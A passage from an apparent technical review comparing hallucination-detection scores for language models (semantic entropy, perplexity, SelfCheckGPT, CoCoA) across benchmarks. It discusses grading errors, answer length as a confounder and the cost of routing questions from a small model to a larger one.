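| GSM8K | 0.536 | 0.554 | 0.682 | 0.669 |
| NQ-Open | 0.645 | 0.672 | 0.696 | 0.700 |
| SQuAD | 0.602 | 0.665 | 0.748 | 0.744 |
| SVAMP | 0.560 | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| TriviaQA | 0.555 | 0.580 | 0.622 | 0.636 |

With Llama 2 7B, by contrast, semantic entropy beat perplexity on six of the eight sets. With GPT-4o-mini, P(True) beat all of these scores on most sets and had a mean AUROC of 0.74, but it was close to chance with most of the open models. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' suggestion that P(True) might become more competitive as models improve.

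Semantic entropy seems to have worked poorly in this setup. Its mean AUROC for GPT-4o-mini was 0.58, against an average of 0.790 in the *Nature* experiments. The weighted version also scored below the discrete one on all eight sets, although Ciosek and colleagues found almost no difference between them when the weights were length-normalized. Villani and colleagues say their weights come from sequence log-likelihoods and don't mention length normalization, so a lack of it may partly explain the weighted version's lower scores. Across all 80 combinations, perplexity scored higher than discrete semantic entropy in 43, lower in 36 and the same in one.

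"Perplexity" may also be the wrong label here. Its AUROC is identical to that of mean token entropy in every combination, which is very unlikely for two different formulas, so one set of numbers is probably a copy of the other. Either way, the score is computed from the token probabilities of one answer.

Villani and colleagues measured AUROC on the same answers that supplied the reference distribution. This overlap probably matters little, because the unsupervised version doesn't use labels, and filling half of the reference data with tokens from hallucinated answers changed the median AUROC by only 0.0002. The choice of formula could matter more, because they designed CES to capture patterns in this data and it ranked first among 44 variants on the same 80 combinations.

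The median answer length was 4 to 15 tokens, depending on the question set. The open models used greedy decoding, while the OpenAI models answered at temperature 0.7. A single language model graded each answer, and grading errors can affect the comparison.

### What grading errors do to the ranking

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, distinguish random grading errors from biased ones. If a grader flips each label with probability $p$, regardless of the answer, a true AUROC of $A$ becomes

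$$A_{\text{noisy}} = A(1-2p) + p$$

With $p = 0.1$, an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.74 and one of 0.70 falls to 0.66. Random errors shrink the distance between each detector's AUROC and 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough questions the ranking stays the same.

The formula is exact when half of the answers are wrong. When wrong answers are rare, the same error rate lowers the measured AUROC much more. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the grader flips 10% of the labels. It then marks 90 wrong answers and 90 correct ones as wrong, so half of its "wrong" labels are mistaken, and the AUROC of 0.80 falls to about 0.65. This matters for tests of accurate models, since as few as 4% of answers were wrong for some combinations in the experiments by Villani and colleagues.

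Biased grading errors can change the ranking of methods. In the five-answer example at the start of this section, suppose answer D is correct but wordy, and the grader marks it wrong because it shares too few words with the reference. Three answers are now marked wrong and two correct. Although the model and both scores for each answer are unchanged, the AUROC of the NLL rises from 0.83 to 1, because D has a high NLL, and the AUROC of semantic entropy falls from 0.83 to 0.58.

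To see how far a choice of grader could take this, Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 uncertainty scores on question-answering tests. They first graded the answers with several language-model judges and averaged the results. Then they looked for the grading method that was most favourable to each score. The table gives the share of tests in which a score finished among the top three:

| Score | Averaged judges | Most favourable grader |
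|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 56% | 67% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| G-NLL | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

Length-normalized semantic entropy reached the top three most often with averaged judges, but G-NLL did so when each score had its most favourable grader. No single study would produce the ranking in the right-hand column, since each score there has its own grader. But a researcher who tried several graders and kept the best one could make perplexity look more than three times as successful. The result is more credible because three of the four researchers also proposed G-NLL, which gained more than most scores from this selection.

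Averaging AUROCs over several judges and prompts makes the estimates more stable. With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's average AUROC could reach 0.04, and using four judges roughly halved it. Some of this variation affects all methods alike and cancels out in a comparison, but a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 from one judge is still very weak evidence that a method is better. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share. Tasks with an exact check, such as running a program against tests, avoid this problem because they don't need a judge.

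### Answer length as a confounder

Answer length does well in this table even though it doesn't measure confidence, which is awkward for the field. With averaged judges, it reached the top three more than twice as often as perplexity, so its success isn't due only to the bias of word-overlap grading against long answers. Long answers to factual questions may be wrong more often, for example because a model that doesn't know the answer writes at length without answering directly.

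Villani and colleagues found a weaker effect. Token count alone had a median AUROC of 0.562, but it was the best of the seven single-generation scores they compared, including CES, in 11 of the 80 combinations.

Any score that grows with length, as both the NLL and semantic entropy tend to, can have a higher AUROC because of this relationship. A simple control is to compare answers of similar length. When Villani and colleagues did this, the AUROC of CES stayed above 0.5 in every length group, so CES measures more than length. Studies could also include length as a baseline, to show how close a word count comes to a score's AUROC.

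### OpenHalDet

Most of the comparisons so far used short factual answers. OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues that also tested entropy probes, covers 17 datasets, including summaries, computer code, tool use and answers based on retrieved documents. The sampling methods all used the same five extra answers per prompt, drawn at temperature 1, and GPT-4o-mini graded the main answers. The table gives the mean AUROC over two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The SelfCheckGPT version tested uses an entailment model to compare the main answer with each sample.

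| Task | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Science problems | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

Semantic entropy beat perplexity in only five combinations of model and task type, all of them in science or code. The SelfCheckGPT results suggest that the samples contained enough information to do better. On mathematics, SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.72 with the same five answers that gave semantic entropy 0.56. SelfCheckGPT scores the answer that the judge graded, while semantic entropy scores the question. SelfCheckGPT also averages comparison scores instead of sorting answers into clusters, so a few mistakes by the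 entailment model do less harm.

Some of the numbers may be unreliable. The summary table contains more than 500 AUROCs, many of them close to 0.5 but none below it, although detectors that perform at chance should fall below 0.5 about half the time. The software may have reversed the direction of any score that did worse than chance, which would inflate the AUROCs of weak detectors and make the table less reliable overall. For the Qwen3 models, several values for perplexity and a sampling-based entropy are also identical to the second decimal, possibly because of copying errors.

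### Final answers and whole solutions

Semantic entropy performed near chance on mathematics in both benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Villani and colleagues measured an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.54 for all ten models. But *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports 0.871 on the same set.

The likely reason is that Pishehvar and colleagues extracted the final answer from each solution before applying the entailment test, as Obeso and colleagues did in their mathematics experiment. Neither benchmark paper mentions this step. Without it, two correct solutions can end with the same number but explain their steps differently, so that neither text implies the other. Pishehvar and colleagues met this problem in an early version of their program, when several samples correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital but added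 different invented details, and the entropy reached its maximum. They also found that adding the question to each answer, as Kuhn and colleagues had done, made their entailment model miss matches between nearly identical answers.

Their study asks when a small model should pass a question on to a larger one. The small model was Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and the large one had 12 billion. For each of 250 problems, the small model wrote ten solutions at temperature 0.7. The token score was the average negative log-probability of one solution from the largest cluster. These are the AUROC values for two targets:

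| Score | Small model is wrong | Small model is wrong and large model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.871 | 0.734 |
| Average negative log-probability | 0.647 | 0.648 |
| Both combined | 0.852 | 0.749 |
| Number of steps in the reference solution | 0.649 | 0.522 |

Semantic entropy was far better than the token score at finding the small model's errors, and adding the token score made it slightly worse. The combination helped only with the second target, by 0.015, well within the variation of about 0.04 that Pishehvar and colleagues saw between repeated runs. The token score's weak performance fits the earlier results for answers that follow a chain of reasoning. Averaging over a whole solution also reduces the effect of uncertainty at the decisive step, so a score based on the most uncertain token might have done better.

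The large model solved only 48% of these problems, which is low for its size on school mathematics, possibly in part because the software cut solutions off after 256 tokens. If a solution stops early, the program extracts an intermediate number as the final answer, and ten such numbers will often disagree. Some of the 0.871 could therefore reflect unfinished solutions instead of uncertainty about the mathematics.

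The last row of the table is a control that few studies include. It tests whether a score does more than identify hard questions. Without it, semantic entropy would look equally impressive on GSM8K and on a set of artificial arithmetic problems. On GSM8K, semantic entropy clearly beat the number of steps, although counting the steps requires the reference solution. On the arithmetic problems, semantic entropy with ten samples did about as well as a rule based only on the number of digits and operations in the question. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, and the rule had 0.839 and 0.830. Token confidence was below chance on these problems.

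With ten samples, semantic entropy detected errors well but was not economical here. If an answer costs 1 unit from the small model and 12 from the large one, drawing ten samples and passing on 56% of the questions costs 10 + 0.56 × 12, or 16.7 units per question. Sending every question straight to the large model costs 12. With five samples, the AUROC for the small model's errors was 0.865 and the total cost was between 9.8 and 11.6 units, with accuracy at least as high as the large model's. With three samples, the AUROC fell to 0.791. A score from one generation would cost 7.7 units if it also passed on 56% of the questions, but it would choose those questions less well.

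### Errors that only one signal catches

A token score should be most useful when all the samples have the same meaning, which makes semantic entropy zero. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Tokens to Semantics* on seven datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. In most tests, they drew ten responses per question at temperature 1. The share of hallucinated responses for which all the samples formed one cluster ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on summaries of invented financial texts.

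Within these cases, they compared the token uncertainty of hallucinated and correct responses. Their score, TopK, is the mean token entropy over the ten responses plus the variance of their average log-probabilities:

$$U_{\text{TopK}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i + \text{Var}_i(\bar\ell_i)$$

Here $H_i$ is the mean token entropy of response $i$, computed from the few most likely tokens, and $\bar\ell_i$ is the average log-probability of its tokens. On six of the seven datasets, the median score was higher for hallucinated responses than for correct ones. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the hallucinated responses scored below the median correct response, compared with the 50% expected from an uninformative score. Token probabilities can therefore identify some of the errors that every sample repeats, but many of these errors score as low as correct answers.

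Pawar and colleagues probably overestimated the share of repeated errors, because they clustered responses by the similarity of their embeddings instead of by entailment. Two summaries of the same text that differ in one figure have very similar embeddings, so they may be put in the same cluster. In one of their examples, the correct answer is December 15, 2022, and the hallucinated answer is December 15, 2021. Semantic entropy might have caught some of the errors it seemed to miss if the clustering had distinguished meanings more accurately.

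They also tested three ways of combining the signals. The first, called Gated, uses semantic entropy if there are at least two clusters and otherwise a classifier trained on token features. The second, Stacked, trains one classifier on both kinds of feature for every question. The third is CoCoA, an existing score that needs no training. It multiplies the NLL of one response $y^*$ by its average dissimilarity to the samples, where $s$ is the similarity of two embeddings:

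$$U_{\text{CoCoA}} = \text{NLL}(y^*) \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - s(y^*, y_i)\right]$$

These are the AUROC values for GPT-4.1-mini, with one version of each method:

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Gated | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.508 | 0.747 | 0.687 | 0.619 | 0.763 |
| AmbigQA | 0.631 | 0.637 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.532 |
| HotpotQA | 0.504 | 0.664 | 0.681 | 0.677 | 0.621 |
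| SQuAD | 0.454 | 0.451 | 0.575 | 0.729 | 0.758 |
| Financial summaries | 0.504 | 0.611 | 0.513 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| Questions on long documents | 0.475 | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.731 | 0.683 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.481 | 0.600 | 0.618 | 0.637 | 0.760 |

The token score was far ahead of semantic entropy on the finance and law questions, where errors often concern an exact date or amount. AmbigQA was the only dataset where semantic entropy was clearly better than chance for this model, and CoCoA gained a little there by using both signals. Across the 26 usable combinations of model and dataset, a Stacked classifier scored best or tied for best in 11, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five, Gated in three and a purely semantic score in one. Stacked had more chances to win than TopK because it came in three versions instead of one, and it also needs labelled examples from the same dataset.

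The datasets contained between 30 and 200 questions, and on each one the best method's confidence interval overlapped a competitor's. Pawar and colleagues therefore conclude that no method is best everywhere.

The SQuAD results also show why a successful combination doesn't prove that two signals complement each other. Semantic entropy and TopK both scored below 0.5, yet the Stacked classifier reached 0.758. Its features included response length, which Pawar and colleagues found to be the strongest feature on SQuAD. Correct answers there are short phrases from a passage, so the classifier could do well by learning that long responses tend to be wrong.

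TopK averages over ten responses, so the experiment also doesn't test single-generation methods. GPT-5.4 returned only one token probability per position, which makes the entropy term zero. That leaves TopK with only the variance between responses, which requires more than one response.

CoCoA multiplies the NLL of a single response by the response's dissimilarity to the samples, so the NLL can add little when the samples agree with it. If all ten samples are identical to the response, the score is zero, however improbable the tokens were. Adding the two signals would preserve the token evidence in these cases, where semantic entropy provides none, but it would require choosing how much weight to give each.
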